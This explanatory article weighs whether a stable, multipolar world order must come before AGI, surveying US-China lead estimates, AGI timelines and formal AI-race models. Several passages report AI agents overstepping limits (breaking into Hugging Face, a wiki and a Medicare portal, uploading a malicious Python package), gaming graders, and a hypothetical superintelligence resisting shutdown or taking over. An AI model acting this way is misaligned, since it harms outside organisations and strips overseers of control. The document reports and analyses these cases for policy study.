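# Must a stable, multipolar world order come before AGI?

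## Background: AGI, the powers building it, and why the order of events matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and both governments treat it as a source of national power. Writers on AI policy therefore disagree about the order of events as well as about safety. Some hold that the great powers must first reach a stable world order, an arrangement under which major war and defection from key agreements are unlikely for decades. Others care more that several independent powers still exist when AGI arrives. Still others propose instead that a responsible country gain a lead first, that countries settle for a limited agreement on AI, or that AGI be built before the wider settlement is reached.

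### The basic terms

An AGI could do the desk work of an accountant, a patent lawyer or a research chemist, and could switch from one to another. Definitions vary, which matters when people compare predictions of when it will arrive. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, an essay on the site of a Stanford security center, defines AGI as equaling or surpassing humans across "a wide range" of cognitive work, which is a much lower bar than nearly all of it. By either standard, the abilities of late-2026 systems are uneven. Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, reports the proof and also calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

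Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It might design a drug or a missile defense that no team of specialists could. In the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared very powerful AI, just short of superintelligence, to a new country of 10 million people, each a Nobel Prize winner in any field you like. Politicians use the word more loosely. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September 2026 that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

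Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. For example, if a company tells an AI agent (a system that acts by itself over many steps) to write a program that passes a test, a misaligned agent might break into the grading software and change the result instead of writing a working program, as an aligned agent would.

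Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor, which is a better researcher and so produces the next model sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this had begun across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI models generate 80% of Anthropic's code, and that a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Writing code is only part of AI research, so these figures show that the process is partly automated. According to the introduction to Fist, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, whether to curb recursive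 self-improvement is the biggest question in the American debate over "pacing", which means intentionally slowing AI development.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A state would have one if it could use AI-designed weapons to disable every other state's forces, including nuclear arsenals, with little fear of retaliation. No state has such a lead today, and writers disagree about whether a lead in AI could grow into one.

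In a multipolar world, several powers can each resist domination by the others, as Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia could for much of the nineteenth century. In a unipolar world, one state or coalition can overpower all the rest, as Rome could around the Mediterranean under Augustus. The world of the 1990s was not unipolar by this definition, because although the United States had far stronger conventional forces than anyone else, Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy it. Having several powers does not guarantee peace, since Europe was multipolar in 1913 and went to war the next year.

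All of these terms count states, and the number of AI systems can be different. Several American companies run competing models, so a world dominated by the United States could still contain many rival AIs. A group of governments could also jointly own a single AI system while staying politically independent. Copies make AI systems harder to count. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Amodei describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. A thousand agents that behave like this are closer to one actor than to a thousand, and they provide little of the mutual restraint that people hope for from having many states.

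### Who is building frontier AI

The leading developers in late 2026 are the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (Astra and Sol) and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI compete with them. Amodei thinks the top American companies are only a few months apart, according to a Ukrainian news report, Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*.

China's AI developers include technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* explains. The country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most of them publish their best models for anyone to download, which makes it hard to earn money but has spread the models widely. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites Fortune's figure that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads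 on Hugging Face in the previous year, more than American ones. According to the same reporting, some Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform at around a fifth of the American cost, while American models remain better at the most complex work.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". China would accept its models lagging by a year or two, spend about ten years catching up in chip production, and meanwhile try to win by putting slightly older AI into factories, robots and drones. On this account, Chinese planners do not really believe in superintelligence, since a lag that long would alarm anyone who did.

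Other countries do little frontier AI development, and Kumari expects them to have limited influence over the rules if the two leaders set the pace. So the world currently has at most two poles in AI, though more states than that could resist conquest with nuclear weapons. Anyone who wants several independent powers to remain until AGI exists has to say whether nuclear weapons alone would make a state independent enough.

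### The size of the American lead

The lead matters to the argument about sequence because it limits how long the leader can wait without losing it. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, quotes and criticizes this reasoning in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

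Estimates of America's current lead over China differ by a factor of about three. President Trump gave the largest in September 2026, telling reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two years. Fraza reports Amodei as saying that the lead usually does not exceed six to twelve months. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has said six to nine months. The best measurements are closer to the lower estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. The article adds two months to the gap to account for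 this, which is its author's own estimate.

Trump did not explain how he got his figure, but it happens to be close to one estimate of how far behind China would be if its developers could not learn from American models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce, and ChinaTalk suspects that the benefit of following the leader is somewhat larger, since followers also buy older training data cheaply and adopt techniques that others have already proven.

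The gap in computing power, or compute, is much wider than the gap between models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for AI hardware, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio between the countries' total compute, or a lead in months. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) uses a ratio of about 9 to 1 for the countries as a whole. Kumari cites a White House report that gives the United States 74% of the world's compute.

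Converting such ratios into time takes some guesswork. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. Parrack compares individual companies and finds a smaller advantage. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but its research may be only about 1.9 times as fast, because running more experiments in parallel does not speed up research proportionally.

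The hardware gap will probably last for some years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that power is of little use without chips. The lead in models is less secure. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and close most of the gap overnight.

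### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predicting events) said 2047. This milestone is harder to reach than AGI as usually understood, since a single occupation can delay it, and the same people might well give earlier dates for AI that does nearly all intellectual work. The panel also answered in April and May, before the acceleration that Amodei describes.

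At the early end, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year. The scenario describes one possible course in detail, and several of its writers thought somewhat later dates were more likely. In January 2025, Amodei (2025) similarly predicted that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. In a later essay, which Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. Amodei can see unreleased models that outside panels cannot, but he also runs a company that profits from high expectations.

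The spread of dates affects whether a stable world order could come before AGI. AGI near 2050 would leave a generation for diplomacy, but AGI before 2030 would leave less time than many ordinary arms control treaties have taken to negotiate.

### Alignment today, and steps that nobody can undo

Methods of alignment are still imperfect, as the behavior of the companies' own agents showed during 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and that the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recounts that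 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Anthropic delayed its next model from November to January to give itself time to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that people can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei gives no reason for that confidence, or for thinking that the company would notice in time if it were wrong.

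The order of events matters largely because some steps may be irreversible. If every step could be reversed, a government that built AGI too early could switch it off, negotiate, and start again. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A misaligned superintelligence might resist any attempt to shut it down. And if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, the others would by definition be too weak to make it give up that advantage, so any later settlement would depend on the winner's goodwill.

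Waiting carries a similar danger. A government can end a pause whenever it chooses, but that would be too late if a rival had secretly used the pause to gain a decisive advantage. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

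## What the claim says, and what would make it true

The demand for a stable, multipolar world order before AGI combines two claims. The order-first claim is that a stable world order must exist before anyone builds AGI. A peace treaty among the great powers would satisfy it if the treaty were already working and seemed likely to last. The plurality condition is that several independent powers must remain until someone has built AGI safely. Even hostile powers can meet this condition, as long as none can overpower the rest.

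### How the two claims can conflict

An order can be stable because one power dominates it. For about two centuries after Augustus, the lands around the Mediterranean saw few wars between states because Rome had no rival there. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could keep a similar peace worldwide, for as long as its advantage lasted, by shutting down every other AI project and disarming its rivals. That world would satisfy the order-first claim but violate the plurality condition.

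A world of several powers can also be unstable, as Europe was in 1913. Nuclear weapons have since made it much more dangerous to start a great-power war, but the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence will not stabilize a race for AGI. If a government believes that losing the race means losing its sovereignty, and thinks this worse than nuclear war, the threat of nuclear war will not deter it. This argument assumes that the winner could dominate the losers completely, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt in *Against racing to AGI*. If they are right, the losers have less to fear and deterrence might still work.

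Stability and plurality also call for conflicting policies. An order that forbids unauthorized AGI needs some way to enforce the ban, and an inspection agency strong enough to close any data center in the world might become the one power that nobody could resist. But a state that can resist enforcement can also cheat. Achieving both aims is therefore harder than achieving either alone, since it requires an agreement that states will keep without a higher authority, perhaps because each can detect and punish the others' violations.

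### Three rival orderings

Other writers would put something else first.

| Ordering | What comes first | What it should secure | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead first | A secure lead for a responsible state or developer | Time to work on safety before a rival catches up | The leader can keep its lead and will really slow down; rivals will not steal the technology or attack |
| Agreement first | A limited, checkable deal on AI | Slower, safer development without a wider settlement | Verification works; the deal can survive quarrels over other matters |
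| Build first | AGI itself | Better tools for making a settlement | Alignment works in time; whoever controls AGI will still accept a fair settlement |

Lead first differs from plain racing because the leader has to stop at some point and use its lead to work on safety. It may still have to race to get that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. Racing for a lead could therefore undo much of the safety benefit the lead was meant to provide.

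Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a plan that puts agreement first, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that spreads development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. It is disputed whether such a deal could work between countries that remain rivals. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives some reason to think it could, citing 2020 research which found that trade and energy cooperation between the European Union and Russia continued through a severe strategic crisis. The example is weaker now, because the EU cut most of its Russian gas imports after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Max also expects cooperation mainly on technical standards and commercial safety, with secrecy and distrust persisting around military and intelligence AI, which a deal on AGI would also have to cover.

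The case for building AGI first depends on how much of the settlement can wait. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that AI creates. But it argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion, the burst of very fast progress that recursive self-improvement might cause. Each side has a reason to insure itself against losing while nobody knows who will win, but the winner has no such reason afterwards.

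### Necessary, helpful, or worth waiting for

The order-first claim has three versions, which differ in strength. The strongest is that order is necessary, so nobody can build AGI safely without it. A weaker version is that order is helpful, because it improves the odds of building AGI safely. Another is that order is worth waiting for, because the improvement outweighs the harm from the delay. Many people could accept that order is helpful and still refuse to postpone AGI for it. The three versions have different implications in three hard cases.

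Suppose the great powers have settled their disputes and run a joint AGI project, but its engineers use an alignment method that passes every test and then fails once the system becomes more capable. The result is a misaligned AGI in a peaceful world. Order could still be necessary for safety, but this example shows that it helps only indirectly, mostly by giving people time and removing reasons to hurry. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which compares cooperation, a Western strategic lead and a global moratorium, concludes that if alignment is very hard "it doesn't matter who develops it". If timelines are long enough, it favors cooperation however hard alignment is, because researchers might use the time to make a breakthrough. If the extra years produced no such progress, the only benefit of a peaceful world would be that countries could agree not to build AGI at all.

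The opposite case is a hostile world in which alignment proves easy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who race for AGI even though they expect to lose by it, because each expects to lose more by coming second. Such governments would not wait for the best safety methods. But if alignment were easy enough, even a hurried laboratory would get it right, and every rival would have an obedient AGI. If "safe" means only that people keep control of their AI systems, one such world is enough to disprove the claim that a stable, multipolar order is necessary. If "safe" also means that nobody uses AGI to start or win a war of conquest, obedient AGIs in hostile hands could still be very unsafe.

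Few published estimates support the claim in its narrower meaning of strict necessity. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years of extra safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Both figures are one researcher's judgment, and even the higher one leaves a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover. The gap between them suggests that cooperation could help a great deal, but it also reflects differences in how much developers invest in safety. The second-best plan relies on one to three years of lead time secured by the US government, without a settlement with China.

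In the last case, the order collapses halfway through development. This could happen to the deal recommended in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. From about 2030, the deal would pause progress in AI software while letting computing power grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal broke down. Total compute would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the deal if the collapse came in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it came in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks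 after a collapse in 2033, or less than a day after one in 2040.

A general peace settlement would have the same weakness if it paused AGI but didn't limit chips. How much this matters depends on how great the danger would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't make things much worse, but if the risk is only 10%, it could. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, replies that the risk may depend less on speed than on how well people understand alignment when the explosion begins, and that understanding would have improved during the years of delay. So a failed attempt could leave the world either better or worse off than no attempt.

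The possibility that a world order could collapse weakens the case for waiting for it more than it weakens the claim that it is necessary. It also means the order has to last until AGI is safely built, which could take a long time. As *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes, the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow collapsed after thirty years.

### An illustrative rule for deciding whether to wait

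Let p₁ be the chance of a safe outcome if AGI comes after a stable order, and p₀ the chance if developers build it without waiting. Let p₀′ be the chance if governments try to establish an order and fail, and let q be the chance that they succeed. Then waiting pays if

q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀′ > p₀.

The left side is the chance of a safe outcome from waiting, averaged over success and failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p₁ = 0.8, p₀ = 0.6 and p₀′ = 0.5. Waiting is then better if q is greater than one third. This threshold is sensitive to how much harm a failed attempt does. If p₀′ were 0.3, q would have to exceed 0.6. The strength of the claim matters a lot in practice because, if order were strictly necessary, p₀ would be zero and waiting would be better however unlikely order was.

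Waiting also exposes the world to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if not. Suppose some other catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The chance of avoiding it for 20 years is then 0.995²⁰, or about 0.905. Multiplying the left side of the rule by this figure raises the threshold for q from one third to about 0.54. For a ten-year wait, the threshold would be about 0.44.

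*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) works out a similar trade-off year by year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year's proportional increase in the chance of a successful deployment is larger than that year's risk of another catastrophe. If safety work reduces the danger of deployment by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to deploy is when the danger has fallen to about 1%. But governments may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% yearly risk of its own destruction would accept a danger of about 9%.

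Few real estimates exist to replace the invented numbers, and they concern cooperation on AI, which is less than a world order. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of takeover under strong international cooperation, which would make p₁ about 0.93 if takeover were the only danger. The value of p₀′ depends partly on how governments design the agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal in *AI 2040* breaks down, the computing power added since the deal began is to be destroyed, which should make a collapse less dangerous. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with this, because the economic cost would be enormous.

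A low chance of reaching a deal would hurt order first more than agreement first. Under agreement first, Washington and Beijing need not delay anything while they negotiate an AI deal, even if they never sign one. Under order first, they would have to hold AGI back throughout the negotiation, so q must cover both reaching the settlement and keeping it. Unless AGI is decades away, holding it back would require some agreement between them, so order first usually needs a limited agreement on AI before it can start.

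The rule leaves out several other things:

- No single person decides whether the world waits. A government may want to wait and still build AGI because it expects a rival to do so.
- The rule counts outcomes only as safe or unsafe. A permanent world dictatorship with well-aligned AI could count as safe, so the rule cannot test the plurality condition unless "safe" includes independence. It also ignores the benefits that people lose by waiting, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs against the risks in a fuller timing model.
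- The numbers are not independent. Governments capable of a lasting settlement would probably build AGI more carefully even without one, so a high q may come with a high p₀. Progress toward peace could also reduce the yearly risk of war during the wait.
- Governments can learn as they go. They could start negotiating, watch whether the other side keeps its early promises, and give up before 20 years have passed.
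- A failed attempt can do harm in many ways that a single value for p₀′ hides. Bostrom's list includes work moving into secret programs or less cooperative states, exemptions that push AI into the military, and an early pause that seems pointless and makes people unwilling to pause again later.

### Williams on "intelligence sequencing"

"Sequencing" has another use in this literature. In *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, Williams (2025) asks which will come first, AGI or decentralized collective intelligence, a network of cooperating problem-solvers with no central controller. Williams argues that whichever comes first will lock itself in, with AGI leading to monopoly and power-seeking and the network leading to lasting cooperation. This choice between kinds of intelligence has little to do with relations between states, since a multipolar world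 could build either kind.

The mathematics does not establish the lock-in. Williams borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D), where x is the share of agents that cooperate, and P_C and P_D are the payoffs from cooperating and competing. If the payoffs are fixed, x moves in the same direction from any mixed starting point, so an early advantage for either approach makes no difference in the long run. Early events can decide the outcome if cooperating has a higher payoff when more agents cooperate, because there is then a tipping point. Williams assumes something like this but gives no formula for it. The rest of the argument relies on analogies with phase transitions in physics and with older technologies that became entrenched. Williams proposes simulations and historical studies to test the theory but reports no results. There are better, more concrete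 reasons to worry about lock-in, such as model weights that nobody can recall and a decisive strategic advantage that nobody can take away.

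## How rivalry affects caution: a model of the race

The order-first, lead-first and agreement-first positions all assume that developers take fewer precautions when they fear losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this assumption into a small mathematical model, which economists and political scientists have been revising since.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. No other team finishes, so only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

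Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 no matter who causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is small, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by skipping a few.

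### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its expected payoff is then about s − d, the chance that its hurried AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

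s − d > s(1 − e), or more simply s > d/e.

So the leader can choose any safety level s up to d/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. The leader has no reason to choose less, because its payoff rises with s. If d/e is more than 1, the leader takes full precautions.

For example, if the lead d is 0.2 and enmity e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 0.6. The runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, or stand aside and get 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. If the leader tried for a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 from standing aside. Either halving enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 0.2.

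### More teams and more information

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's expected lead. The n capabilities divide the range from 0 to μ into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the expected gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1). That is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. If μ is no larger than e, the overall risk of disaster is

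1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

When μ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If μ is larger than e, some leaders are far enough ahead to take full precautions, and the formula gains another term, but extra teams still add risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the same two-team example, the risk is 50% if no team knows any capability, even its own, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if all capabilities are public. The race is always at least as safe when teams know nothing, but which of the other two cases is riskier can change. If skill matters much more (μ = 2), the risk is 19% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, a leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. When they are private, a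 team cuts corners if its own capability is low, and such teams rarely win. For the same reason, extra teams can reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal.

### What the formula implies for sequencing

A stable world order would lower e, because states would have less to fear from each other's success, and a secure lead would raise d. Since e and d are parts of the same fraction, halving e does as much good as doubling d, and the formula favors neither order first nor lead first. Safety falls as n, the number of competing projects, rises. This need not count against the plurality condition, because independent states can share a project. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects, along with building trust and agreeing on common aims.

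In practice, d and e may not be independent. A country that sees its rival moving toward a decisive strategic advantage has more to lose by coming second, so its e rises. If a drive for the lead doubles both d and e, the leader has no more room for safety than before. Enmity in the model covers everything a team loses when a rival wins, not just dislike, so a believable promise to share the benefits of AGI would reduce e even between governments that detest each other.

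The model also gives some support to reaching agreement first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff that amounts to expected safety multiplied by 1 − e(n − 1)/n. With two teams and μ = e = 0.5, expected safety is one third and the average payoff is 0.25. If a rule forced both teams to take full precautions, the more capable team would still win, but the average payoff would rise to 0.75. Before they knew who was ahead, both teams would expect to gain from the rule, even if their enmity stayed the same. The runner-up would still be tempted to break the rule, so it would need verification.

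None of these numbers can be measured directly in the real race. A lead of 0.2 means the runner-up would have to give up 0.2 of safety to catch up, and nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into that unit. Nobody has measured e between Washington and Beijing either. The model can therefore support claims about which changes make a race safer, but not about how much safer they make it.

### One winner, one prize, and a known risk

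The model assumes that a single winner takes a single prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing line. Countries compete over economic output, but they do not race for it, because a country that falls behind can catch up later. If AGI is similar, whoever comes second loses little, and there is less pressure to sacrifice caution for speed.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be far worse than defeat. It measures the winner's advantage, W, and the harm from losing control of the AI, C, relative to the value of a safe win. On the scale used in *Racing to the Precipice*, these payoffs give an enmity of e = W/(1 + C). With W = 1, enmity is 1 if C is 0, but only 0.2 if C is 4. So governments can become more careful without becoming friendlier if they come to fear the technology more.

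In this model each of two states either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Suppose the two are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Working through the payoffs gives three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.
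- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A stable world order could make the most difference in the middle range, where it would only have to give each side confidence that the other will pause, without changing what either wants. Roussel and colleagues find that when one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. That is a problem for the lead-first approach, which depends on the leader being able to slow down.

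*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally no matter who caused it, each player expects the same harm whether it deploys now or waits, so the prospect of a worse disaster deters neither. The results differ because this model assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate, so waiting does not make anyone safer. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses does reduce the danger. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain governments only if they believe that their own restraint makes a disaster less likely.

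*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, whereas real developers have to guess. If they underestimate the danger, the true safety of the winner's AI is lower than d/e, and having a lead or a friendlier rival does not correct the mistake.

### When safety does not simply cost speed

Precautions often take time, as when Anthropic delayed its next model. But some safety work also makes AI systems more reliable and therefore more useful, so developers have reason to do it even in a race. Research can also make a given level of capability safer, though this may have downsides.

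*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. It finds that making the technology safer can increase the overall risk. For example, both states might leave a weapon alone if it had a 30% chance of causing a disaster, but both might deploy it if research cut the chance to 10%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder version of this effect. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if AI companies kept to the same pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%.

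Stafford and colleagues also qualify the result that a larger lead is safer. A laggard holds back if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance, and the race then becomes more dangerous if it catches up. But a laggard that is both hostile and fairly capable will gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. The danger then falls if it draws level, because it can compete without being so reckless. In their model, a larger lead sometimes increases the risk but lower enmity never does, so order first has a modest advantage over lead first that the simple formula does not show.

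### Races in which rivals can react

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once, whereas real developers watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. If it is intermediate, the firms may race or pace themselves, and if it is high, racing is no longer stable. Selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves without a treaty, but only if the danger is large enough and they recognize it.

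These firms find restraint harder to sustain when they can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer concerns a different problem, in which teams learn how able their rivals are before making a single choice. Here each firm sees what its rival is doing and can respond, so verification helps.

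Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that transparency is not enough without trust. In its model, each firm would stop if the other did, but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

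Gan models a race among three AI companies, from the point where AI automates the engineering side of AI research to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. Even a common rule that delays them by at most a year lowers the chance to 47%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces them. The results illustrate how competition could produce such a race, but they are not a forecast.

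Here too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average.

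These models differ on what one careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the winner's prize relative to what every surviving company keeps. One company's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to all. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once, since nobody could then get ahead. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same publications.

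### Experiments with race games

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of participants play a race of at least five rounds. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

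The experiment did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. The response to the opponent was the more robust finding. The effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

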